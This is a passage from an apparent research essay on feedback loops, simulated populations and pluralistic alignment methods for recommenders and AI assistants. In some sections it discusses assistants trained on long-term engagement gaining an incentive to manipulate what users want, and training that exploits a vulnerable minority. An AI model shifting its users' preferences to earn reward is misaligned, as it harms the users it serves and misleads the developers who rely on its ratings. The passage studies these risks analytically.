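Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects at the 5% level. Turning it on had modest effects on average. For instance, it made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky. The change in opinions seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, so the average doesn't describe either them or Democrats well, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

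The difference between the two columns bears on the fourth premise. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and people who were new to it began to follow such accounts. If they had gone back to a chronological feed after the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. The same chronological feed can therefore show two people different posts depending on which feeds they used before, contrary to the assumption in performative prediction that a given system always produces the same data.

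This could explain why switching off the algorithms in 2020 changed so little, since users had already built their networks with the algorithms' help. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from other users in ways the researchers did not measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry.

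### Why simulations find more than trials

The simulations and the trials disagree less when we compare the same outcomes. The simulations mostly track what people consume, and the trials also find changes in consumption. Liu and colleagues' participants watched different videos, and X users followed different accounts. The weak or absent effects are mainly on political attitudes, which none of the simulations models separately from people's tastes for content. Most of the researchers measured polarisation directly, so these results don't simply reflect opposite movements cancelling out, as they did in the two-group example.

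These feedback loops may also be weak in real life. Unlike the users in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, people have families, jobs and other sources of news, and they ignore many recommendations. YouTube's sidebar also dropped far-right videos quickly, which suggests that its recommender can adjust when viewers return to more moderate videos.

Or the trials may be too short. Suppose a feed strengthens someone's taste by 0.1% each day. After ten days the taste is 1% stronger, a change that no survey could detect. After five years it is about six times as strong. Now suppose other influences also pull the taste back toward its original strength, closing 1% of the gap each day. After ten days the taste is again about 1% stronger, but it can never become more than about 11% stronger. A ten-day trial cannot distinguish these two cases, however many people take part.

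The trials may also leave most of the loop unchanged. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms influence what people post, because they reward some kinds of content with a larger audience. When a few thousand people get a different feed, journalists and activists still write for the millions who have the old one, and the recommender still learns mainly from untreated users. A full release would change both what people post and what the recommender learns. That could make the effects larger, but it might also weaken them if, for instance, people tire of material that has become common.

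The trials are fairly strong evidence against rapid, runaway changes in the average user's political attitudes. The simulations with unlimited drift should not serve as forecasts. A slow feedback loop remains quite possible, and so does one that works through what people publish and whom they follow. The experiment on X gives some direct support for the second kind.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign users to a treatment and measure them repeatedly for years. If the loop is weak, the effect should level off early and fade when the treatment ends, but if the loop is strong, the effect should keep growing. Researchers could also change the feed for an entire community, including the people who write most of its posts, and train a separate recommender on its data. If this produced larger effects than a trial on scattered individuals, it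 would show that the usual design misses part of the loop.

Letting people choose from an unranked list outside the platform would also help. If their choices there stay the same while their clicks change, the recommender has altered their behaviour but not their tastes, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Finally, platforms could randomly assign new users to different feeds before they follow anyone, which would avoid comparing groups that an older algorithm has already influenced.

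### From feeds to chat assistants

An assistant trained on its users' ratings has the same feedback loop as a recommender system, because its answers affect who keeps using it and what they later rate highly. Stable scores would not show that the outcome was good, and a rising average could partly reflect dissatisfied users leaving.

The time horizon used in training matters for both recommenders and assistants. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), training a recommender for long-term results gives it an incentive to manipulate what users want, but even systems trained only for immediate results can shift preferences in undesirable ways. An assistant trained on ratings of single answers is closer to these short-term systems. If a developer instead rewarded it when users came back the next month, changing their preferences could become a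 way to earn the reward. The paper recommends estimating such shifts and penalising them during training.

A feed responds largely to each user's own clicks, so it can move the +1 and −1 groups in opposite directions. But a single assistant trained on pooled ratings gives both groups much the same answers. If the +1 group is larger, its ratings will dominate and both groups will see more of what it likes. The more likely danger is then that people become more alike, as they did under Chaney and colleagues' popularity-based recommender. An assistant that remembers its users can adapt to each of them, which brings back the risk that they drift apart. Saved memories could also outlast a change of model, as followed accounts outlasted a change of feed on X.

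Assistants also write their answers on demand, whereas a feed depends on what other people have posted. An assistant's effects therefore depend less on how publishers react, so a trial of an assistant captures more of the loop than a trial of a feed. It still misses the effect of retraining the model on everyone's ratings after a full release.

Thumbs-up ratings are closer than viewing time to what people say they want. But in Milli and colleagues' study of re-sorted feeds, people's stated wishes favoured their own side. Ratings could likewise make an assistant both more pleasant and more one-sided.

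We can't infer from the recommender trials how strong these effects are for assistants. Developers could begin to measure them by asking new and long-standing users to compare the same pairs of answers. But the two groups might differ because some kinds of people stay longer than others, so a better test would be to delay access for a random group and compare its choices with those of people who started immediately.

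## Simulated populations and how far to trust them

An experiment that could reveal a slow feedback loop would take years and would have to change the assistant for a whole community. A simulation can cover the same period in minutes, so researchers often start with one. In an agent-based model, such as the recommender simulations in the previous section, they write equations for how each simulated person behaves, and a computer calculates what the population does. More recently, researchers have also used language models to play the people. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) uses such agents to forecast an official index of consumer confidence. It describes them as an extension of agent-based modelling and notes concerns about over-interpreting them.

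### A thousand users and their assistants

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers describes each person's values. Forty stand for values that matter throughout society, and 20 for values that matter only within a particular group. Another list, called the environment, gives the values that would serve a person best under current conditions. Each simulation lasts 10,000 steps, and by default the environment moves by 0.002 at every step. In some versions it also jumps suddenly, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

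Each assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

The assistant's learning rate λ is 0.1, so the estimate closes a tenth of the gap each time. The user's values change too:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w_L\,(E_t - V_t) + w_S\,(\bar V_t - V_t) + \text{noise}$$

The assistant pulls the user toward its estimate of their values with a strength α of 0.1. Learning from experience pulls the user toward the environment $E$ at a rate $w_L$ of 0.05, and social influence pulls them toward the average of their friends' values, $\bar V$, with a strength $w_S$ of 0.05. The assistant's estimate is a running average of the user's past values, so it is always slightly out of date and pulls the user back toward what they used to value.

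### A cost that feedback misses

We can work out the effect for a single pair if we leave out friends and noise and let the environment move steadily in one direction. After a while the environment, the user and the assistant all move 0.002 per step, with fixed gaps between them.

The assistant moves by a tenth of its distance from the user, so that distance must be 0.02. At that distance, the assistant pulls the user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. The user still has to advance by 0.002, so experience must push them forward by 0.004. Experience supplies 0.05 times the user's distance from the environment, which must therefore be 0.08. If the assistant had no influence, experience would need to supply only 0.002, and the user would lag by 0.04. In general, for an environment moving at speed $v$,

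$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{v}{w_L}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{gap between user and assistant} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

Tomašev and colleagues also define a utility score, which is 1 when values fit the environment perfectly. It combines the user's own fit with the assistant's, because the assistant acts for the user. The table shows the results of their formulas at three levels of influence.

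| Assistant's influence | User behind environment | Assistant behind user | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.874 |

A developer who asked users how well the assistant reflected their values would get the same answer in every row, so this feedback would miss the harm completely. The simulated users have no better information. They decide how often to rely on the assistant by how closely it matches them, so they rely on it 99.8% of the time in all three cases. At the default settings the harm is small, about one hundredth of the maximum utility, but it grows quickly with the assistant's influence. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm. With λ at 0.5 and the default influence, the user's lag would be 0.048.

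These figures depend on the environment moving in a constant direction. In the simulations, the environment normally takes each step in a random direction, so it often turns back. By my calculation, the typical lag for a single pair is then only about 0.009 with the assistant's influence and 0.006 without it. The assistant still slows the user down, but it no longer doubles the lag.

Tomašev and colleagues got a more dramatic result when they suddenly moved the environment by 1.5 units at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users recovered quickly when the assistant's influence was 0.1, but at 0.5 they seemed stuck with outdated values while continuing to use their assistants heavily. The researchers call this a persistent state, but they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in the basic model, so these users are still recovering, though very slowly. At the default learning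 rates, the formulas imply that 120 steps after a shock, a user would still have 37% of the original error with an influence of 0.5, 6% with an influence of 0.1, and almost none without the assistant.

### What groups and networks change

Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same environment, the population's average values follow the same path whatever the social network looks like. When two friends influence each other, one moves up as much as the other moves down, so the changes cancel in the average. A single pair can then represent the average user exactly, much as one household can represent a population that meets Gorman's condition.

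The proof requires friends to influence each other equally. The rule in the simulations doesn't quite meet this requirement, because people move toward the average of their friends. Someone whose only friend has twenty other friends follows that friend closely but has little influence on them.

The average is much less useful when groups have different needs. Suppose that values of +1 suit half the population best, values of −1 suit the other half, and neither environment changes. The groups then settle at

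$$\pm\frac{w_L}{w_L + 2w_S}$$

With the default settings, the two groups settle a third of a unit on either side of zero, so everyone ends up two thirds of a unit from the values that suit them. If social influence were ten times weaker, the groups would settle at about ±0.83, and if it were ten times stronger, at about ±0.05. The average is zero in every case. The mean also stayed fixed in the previous section, but there the two groups drifted apart instead of moving together.

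The assistants do not cause this convergence. In the main model, each assistant learns only from its own user. When the environment is constant, the assistant's values come to match the user's, and it stops influencing the user. In an extension of the model, each assistant also moves toward fixed values chosen by its developer. This version is the closest to an assistant trained on pooled feedback. If the developer's values are zero and influence the assistant as strongly as its user does, the groups settle at ±0.5 even without social influence, and at ±0.25 with the default social influence.

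The network also affects how far one person's lag spreads. In a random network, if 10% of users have assistants with outdated estimates, the whole population follows its environment about 10% less well. The damage is considerably greater if a few people have most of the connections and they are the ones with outdated assistants. The paper's formula weights each person's gap by how central that person is. The total therefore depends on the covariance between centrality and lag, as total spending depended on the covariance between payments and households' propensities to spend.

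All of this could change under another rule for social influence, such as the paper's suggestion that people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own. If the two groups started at +1 and −1 and people ignored anyone more than one unit away, the groups would never converge.

### Assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that each group has a best set of values at each moment and that experience leads people toward it, so any delay is harmful by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't be used to distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values might protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights. In that case, the same lag of 0.08 would be an advantage.

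The paper also calls α "alignment strength" and assumes that an assistant gains more influence over its users as it becomes better aligned with them, on the grounds that people will trust it more. That is plausible, but an assistant could follow its user's wishes closely without changing the user's mind. In the formulas, its influence would then be zero and the user would lag by 0.04, the same as without the assistant. The result describes the effect of influence that pulls people toward their past, not a drawback of alignment in general.

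I am also not convinced that the evidence for influence supports this pull. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. It also cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. In both, the AI moved people toward the views built into the interaction, not back toward what they used to believe. That looks more like the extension with developer-chosen values.

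Finally, everyone in the main model has an assistant and responds to it in the same way, adapting at the same rate even though people differ in what suits them. If half of them learned from experience at a rate of 0.08 and the other half at 0.02, the average rate would still be 0.05. With the other settings at their defaults, the fast learners would lag by 0.05 and the slow learners by 0.2. The average lag would be 0.125, compared with 0.08 for someone who learns at the average rate. A model of 1,000 users with identical learning rates omits this effect, which is another example of Jensen's inequality.

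### Language models that play people

A researcher can simulate a person by describing them in a prompt and asking a language model to answer as they would. The researcher doesn't have to choose equations for how people learn or influence one another, and can compare the model's answers with those of real people.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed tests. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, to measure how consistent people were with themselves. In the original version of the paper, agents built from the interviews predicted people's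 survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the following results for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
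| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts such as age, race and party were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interviews made predictions of people's answers much more accurate, but they did not improve predictions of how people behaved in the economic games, where the simulated people acted more like textbook maximisers than the real people did.

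Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, where they tested language models prompted to imitate specific people. They built these digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. On a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, the twins scored 0.748, models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

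The twins did not reliably match averages either. Their mean answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error to expect from asking only ten people. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

The two papers measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues, in the original version, calculated correlations across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting common opinions, even if it can't tell people apart. The questions also differed. An interview about someone's life and politics is a good guide to their answers on a survey about the same topics, but Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about unfamiliar situations. Developers who want to know how people will respond to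 a new AI system are also asking about an unfamiliar situation, so I expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

Opinion pollsters have found a similar pattern. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points, and more data and bigger models did not help. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, and three of Park's team founded a company that sells simulations, so both groups have a commercial interest in the answer.

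Repeating a simulation doesn't reveal this kind of error. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared the human answers with 21 synthetic datasets made with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples came to match their own earlier results closely, but they didn't match the human results as closely.

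### The right average with too little variation

Simulated answers vary less than human ones, and this is the failure that matters most for this subject. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also resembled the same language model given no information about the person more than they resembled the people they imitated. Park and colleagues found that answers based on demographic facts had 70% of the human standard deviation. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. They cite a 2024 paper by Bisbee and colleagues, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, as earlier evidence that synthetic answers vary too little. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates Canadians' views of their country's AI strategy, notes that such answers can also be less stable than human ones.

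A simulation with 87% of the real standard deviation is probably accurate enough for estimating an average, but it can undercount people at the extremes. Suppose that a trait such as emotional dependence on a chatbot is normally distributed, and that people more than three standard deviations above the mean come to serious harm. The table shows how many of a million people such a simulation, with the right mean, would place in the upper part of the distribution.

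| | Real population | Simulation with 87% of the spread | Simulation with 70% of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation above the mean | 159,000 | 125,000 | 77,000 |
| More than 3 standard deviations above the mean | 1,350 | 280 | 9 |

The better simulation misses about four fifths of the people at serious risk, and the other misses more than 99% of them. The calculation is hypothetical, because the 70% and 87% figures come from ordinary survey questions and nobody knows the true distribution of dependence. Still, a modest error in the spread leads to a much larger error in the tail. A developer who checked only the averages would find nothing wrong with either simulation.

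Interaction between people can make the problem worse. In Granovetter's model of a riot with an average threshold of 25, nearly all of 100 people join if the standard deviation of the thresholds is 13.5. A simulation with 87% of that standard deviation, or about 11.7, would predict only a handful of rioters, because it is below the critical value of about 12.2.

A simulation can even score better on accuracy by varying less. Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. In the economic games, it had smaller average errors than any of the prompted simulations because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. When individual behaviour is hard to predict, guessing a typical answer for everybody tends to keep errors small, but it reduces the simulated population to copies of one representative agent.

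We can't fix this just by stretching the answers until they have the right standard deviation, because simulated people often differ in the wrong ways. In the demographic simulations by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. It was still 0.38 when the simulations used interviews and surveys. Individual answers varied too little but were too predictable from ideology, so stretching them would exaggerate the stereotypes of liberals and conservatives.

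The Pew Research Center found the same combination of errors. Simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

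*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models predicted particular groups' answers less accurately than the survey's overall average did. Depending on the topic, they shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes or less education. So a simulation of many different people can be less accurate than a simulation of one average person. Similarly, an economic model with the wrong kind of hand-to-mouth household could get the direction of a response wrong.

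Better data and training help. Park and colleagues found that training on the answers of other participants as well as interviews and surveys closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic simulation and real people across eight kinds of distortion. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites another project in which training on individual responses improved the match to answer distributions in new studies by 26%. But newer models don't necessarily preserve more variation. In the demographic simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 lost a lot of it, while the older GPT-4o lost little.

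Some distortions are a particular problem for studying AI. The twins tested by Peng and colleagues accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they simulated and thought online targeting less intrusive. They also tended to know the right answer when people did not. Simulations using such twins would probably underestimate both distrust of AI and the number of people who believe its mistakes. The earlier experiments on manipulation and validation-seeking also used language models as users. Their finding that training can exploit a minority holds even if those users are not typical, but their percentages apply to real populations only if they are.

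### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, even if no real assistant behaves that way. The single-pair calculation refutes the claim that an assistant must be harmless if it always matches its user's values, because it gives a case where the match stays the same while the user's situation gets worse. Similarly, the two groups that converge while their average stays at zero show that a population can change without its average changing.

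Equations can also show which quantities matter. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the harm depends on how strong the assistant's influence is compared with its learning rate, and on whether conditions keep changing in one direction. The convergence of groups depends on how strongly people influence one another compared with how much they learn for themselves. These findings can help experimenters choose what to test. A developer could, for instance, randomly vary how quickly an assistant's memory of its user goes out of date and measure how fast people's views change after a major event.

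Tomašev and colleagues suggest using simple models like theirs to decide what to study with language-model agents. For example, they propose giving agents different cultural backgrounds and watching whether their values converge. The agents would probably start out too similar, so researchers would first need to make them vary as much as real people do. Researchers would also need a control group of agents that never interact, to separate the effects of interaction from the language model's tendency to give typical answers.

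We can't estimate the size of an effect from either kind of simulation without measurements from real people. A lag of 0.08 has no natural unit, and a step could be a day or a year, so a recovery that takes 120 steps could last four months or 120 years. Language-model agents give answers in real units, but the effects can be far too large. In the five experiments run by Park and colleagues, even the simulations with interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. They were much better at ranking the experiments, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, although five experiments are too few to rely on.

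Economists had the same difficulty with their simulated households. Kaplan and Violante could tell that their one-asset model understated spending only because other researchers had measured how real households use extra money. Nobody has comparable measurements of how much an assistant changes its users' values, or how much that effect varies between users.

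## Methods that keep the distribution, and the errors each corrects

Researchers have proposed several ways for developers to keep track of how people differ instead of reducing everyone's feedback to one score. Each fixes part of the inference from a high score to a good outcome. Most address the first premise, that pooled comparisons recover average utility, or the second, that an average is enough to determine the total effect.

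### Recording who chose what

Shirali and colleagues correct Direct Preference Optimization by using pairs of choices by the same person, which reveal how much tastes vary. They train a model to predict how often one person makes both of two given choices, use it to estimate the variance, and add the term that the standard method omits. In an artificial test with three types of user, the standard method favoured a middle response, while the corrected method favoured the responses on either side, which had higher average utility.

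An exact correction needs more data. Suppose there are $n$ equally common types of user, and a developer asks one person of each type about every pair of responses. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the scores that type $i$ gives to a and b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that this type picks a are $e^{\Delta_i}$, so if people choose independently,

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick a})}{P(\text{all pick b})} = e^{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n} = e^{n\bar\Delta}$$

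The unanimous cases therefore reveal the average gap $\bar\Delta$. For example, if one type has a gap of 4 and two types each have a gap of −1.5, the average is 1/3 in favour of a. In the merged data, a wins only 45% of comparisons, but it wins 73% of the unanimous verdicts, which correctly favour a.

The method discards most of the data, because these three people agree only 4.5% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such data can reliably find the right answer only if it discards the disagreements. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data with the averages. This uses every comparison, but developers must train and store a reward model for each type.

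### Playing responses against each other

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't score responses or need information about annotators. Developers estimate how often people prefer each response to every other, then set up a two-player game. Each player chooses a probability for every response, staying within a set distance of the starting model, and the payoff is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The trained model uses a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no other permitted strategy beats on average.

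Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 80%. These preferences form a cycle, so no single set of scores could represent them. If the model can use any probabilities, at equilibrium it gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time.

If one response beats all the others, Nash learning gives it every time, as far as the distance limit allows. It would still choose the majority's option in the earlier example where a 15% minority felt strongly and lost by 47 to 53. But Gölz and colleagues prove that it limits the damage for any population whose members each follow a Bradley–Terry model.

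To see where the limit comes from, let $m(d)$ be a user's rate of choosing the better of two responses minus the rate of choosing the worse, when their utilities differ by $d$. This margin rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the line $\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$ and above the line $m(1)\,d$, where β is the temperature. For any two responses x and y, it follows that

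$$m(u(x) - u(y)) \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,u(x) - m(1)\,u(y)$$

If x comes from the trained model and y from the best permitted one, the left side averages at least zero, because nothing beats the trained model on average. The best average utility is therefore at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}/m(1)$ times the trained model's average utility, a factor of about half the temperature when β is large. This limit equals the lower bound for every method.

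This guarantee holds no matter how unevenly developers sample the pairs. In RLHF, frequent comparisons with a third response can reverse the ranking of two others. This cannot happen in Nash learning, because it compares responses head to head.

### A guarantee for every group

A model can also serve the population well overall but serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group that developers list in advance. The groups can overlap, so one user might be a parent, a nurse and a person over 60. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million models. Their method instead keeps one set of response probabilities for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the sets for their groups. Each new comparison from a user adjusts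 the sets and weights for that user's groups.

With enough data, the bound of about half the temperature holds for each group, measured against the best fixed mixture of responses for that group. If members of a group share a favourite response and the model is free to give it, the loss disappears. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, dividing users this way cannot improve the worst case.

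Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means the group did as well as it would with its own best fixed mixture.

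| | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every response equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With the coffees, Nash learning raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than it was with no training. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so arbitrary groups might benefit less. The method also requires knowing each user's groups, both in training and in use. It needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to be as accurate for a group with 1% of users as for the whole population.

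### Predicting how far people disagree

The second premise fails because a developer who knows average utility can still overlook serious harm to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Training fits these distributions so that the probability of a random score for response A exceeding one for response B matches how often annotators chose A over B. The spread of scores represents disagreement between people or instructions, so it doesn't disappear as the data grow.

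Developers can then score a response by the low end of its range of ratings. If everyone gives response A 7 out of 10, while 95% of people give B a 9 and the rest give it a 1, B has the higher average (8.6 versus 7) but A has the higher first percentile (7 versus 1).

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The reward model had no data on which instructions an annotator had followed. Even so, its predicted scores varied much more for reasons unrelated to the text when it was trained on the mixture than on either half. The table shows its results on jailbreaks.

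| Reward model trained on the merged data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ordinary scoring | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from cautious scoring, and predicting a range did not help by itself. Cautious scoring can also suppress good answers. For example, accurate information about vaccines would get a low score if a small group strongly objected to it. The ranges come from anonymous comparisons, so they depend on assumptions about how scores vary.

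### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for whichever group is currently worst off. They start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its assigned annotators' choices, and repeat until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update is then meant to raise the average score of the group where it is lowest.

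The MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. By the second group's standards, a language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model 56–60% of the time, compared with 45–46% after ordinary training at the ten-to-one ratio. The difference was only 2 to 8 percentage points when ordinary training used equal numbers from both groups. That may be the fairer comparison, because the experiment's annotators originally came from an even mix.

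MaxMin-RLHF has trouble with small groups, since each group's reward model learns only from that group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the experiments on film reviews and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before it came close to treating both groups equally. They propose learning common features from everyone and fitting only the weights on those features separately for each group. In a mathematics task where the minority wanted guiding questions, this raised the minority's average score from 0.14 to 0.29 when that group supplied 5% of the data. At 15% and 20%, however, ordinary MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, so sharing features is a disadvantage once a group has enough data of its own.

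It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because comparisons show only the gaps between the scores a group gives different responses. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change its predicted choices, but it might make another group the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a ranking that never depends on such constants. Developers who want to protect the worst-off group therefore need to measure each group's gain from a common baseline, such as the untrained model.

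MaxMin-RLHF can cause harm when people like what harms them. In an earlier example, 98% of users rated good advice 8 and encouragement of a harmful habit 2, while the other 2%, the vulnerable users, rated them 5 and 9. If everyone gets good advice, the vulnerable users give the lowest ratings. An assistant that cannot tell users apart would maximize the lowest group average by encouraging the habit 30% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 6.2. The vulnerable users would be more satisfied, but all users would be exposed to harm.

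### How many types are enough

Economists could often replace a full distribution of households with two or three types if they gave each type the right debts and income. A few types could also be enough for an AI model if they capture who responds strongly and who is most exposed. Age and sex may not identify these people well, since demographic facts added little accuracy to the survey simulations described earlier.

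More types also leave less data for each. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias from pooling different people and random error from small samples. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and a group's mean differs from the population's by 0.5. The group's own average estimates its mean better than the population average does once the group has more than 16 ratings. If the difference is only 0.1, it needs more than 400. The paper also lets people share features while keeping personal weights, which makes a reward model for each user or cluster more practical.

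*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward models without naming types of annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, about 70% of the reward models should score A higher. The paper proves that a small set can come close to this for a diverse population. Because the method uses only these shares, it preserves how many people disagree but not how strongly each side feels.

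These results do not give a number of types that suits every purpose. A developer could split each type in two, retrain and check whether the predicted outcome changes. If a rare harm matters, the check has to include it, because a model with two types may predict average satisfaction perfectly and still miss that harm.

### A floor under each person's welfare

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a way to limit harm to individuals as well as groups. It summarises a model by its impact, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the model favours each quality of a response in the questions people actually ask. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much that person values the corresponding quality. Zero welfare means the model does no better for that person than choosing between two responses at random.

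Suppose there are two qualities, detail and bluntness, and the impact on each runs from −1 (never) to 1 (always). The majority, 90% of users, values both at 1, while the minority values detail at 1 and bluntness at −4. Average welfare is highest when the model is always detailed and always blunt, but the minority's welfare is then −3. The table shows what happens when the developer sets a floor.

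| Floor for the minority | Blunt answers | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | −3 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 75% | 1.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.125 |

Because welfare is a simple sum, the best model under a floor is easy to compute. The paper proves that this model also maximises a weighted total of welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the last row, the minority's weight has to rise from 0.1 to 0.225.

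The researchers applied the framework to 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses. Maximising average welfare and ordinary RLHF both left some people worse off than random choice did. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but tighter floors reduced average welfare more. This reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to satisfy.

The guarantee holds only if welfare is a weighted sum of the measured qualities and developers know roughly which questions people will ask. It also concerns preferences, so a person who enjoys having their delusions confirmed could be far above the floor while becoming seriously ill. To correct the second premise for that kind of harm, developers need to measure how people fare as well as what they like.

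### Why better feedback leaves two premises untouched

None of these methods accounts for what happens when many people use the model. In the admissions example, a developer could know every applicant's tastes exactly and guarantee each of them a helpful assistant, but there would still be only 100 places. The third premise fails because of the situation people are in, so more detailed ratings of the answers each person receives cannot fix it.

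The fourth premise has a similar problem. A reward model for each group describes its members' tastes at the time they gave feedback. If unhappy members of the worst-off group leave, that group's average rises and the method appears to have succeeded.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, note that a fixed set of reward models also fails for new kinds of people or changed preferences unless developers retrain it. They propose a model that infers a person's tastes from a few recent choices. They prove that one simple version makes lasting errors if it is given only the choices, and that adding response times can correct these errors because they indicate how strongly someone feels. This method helps an assistant keep up with changing tastes, but does not show whether the assistant caused the change.

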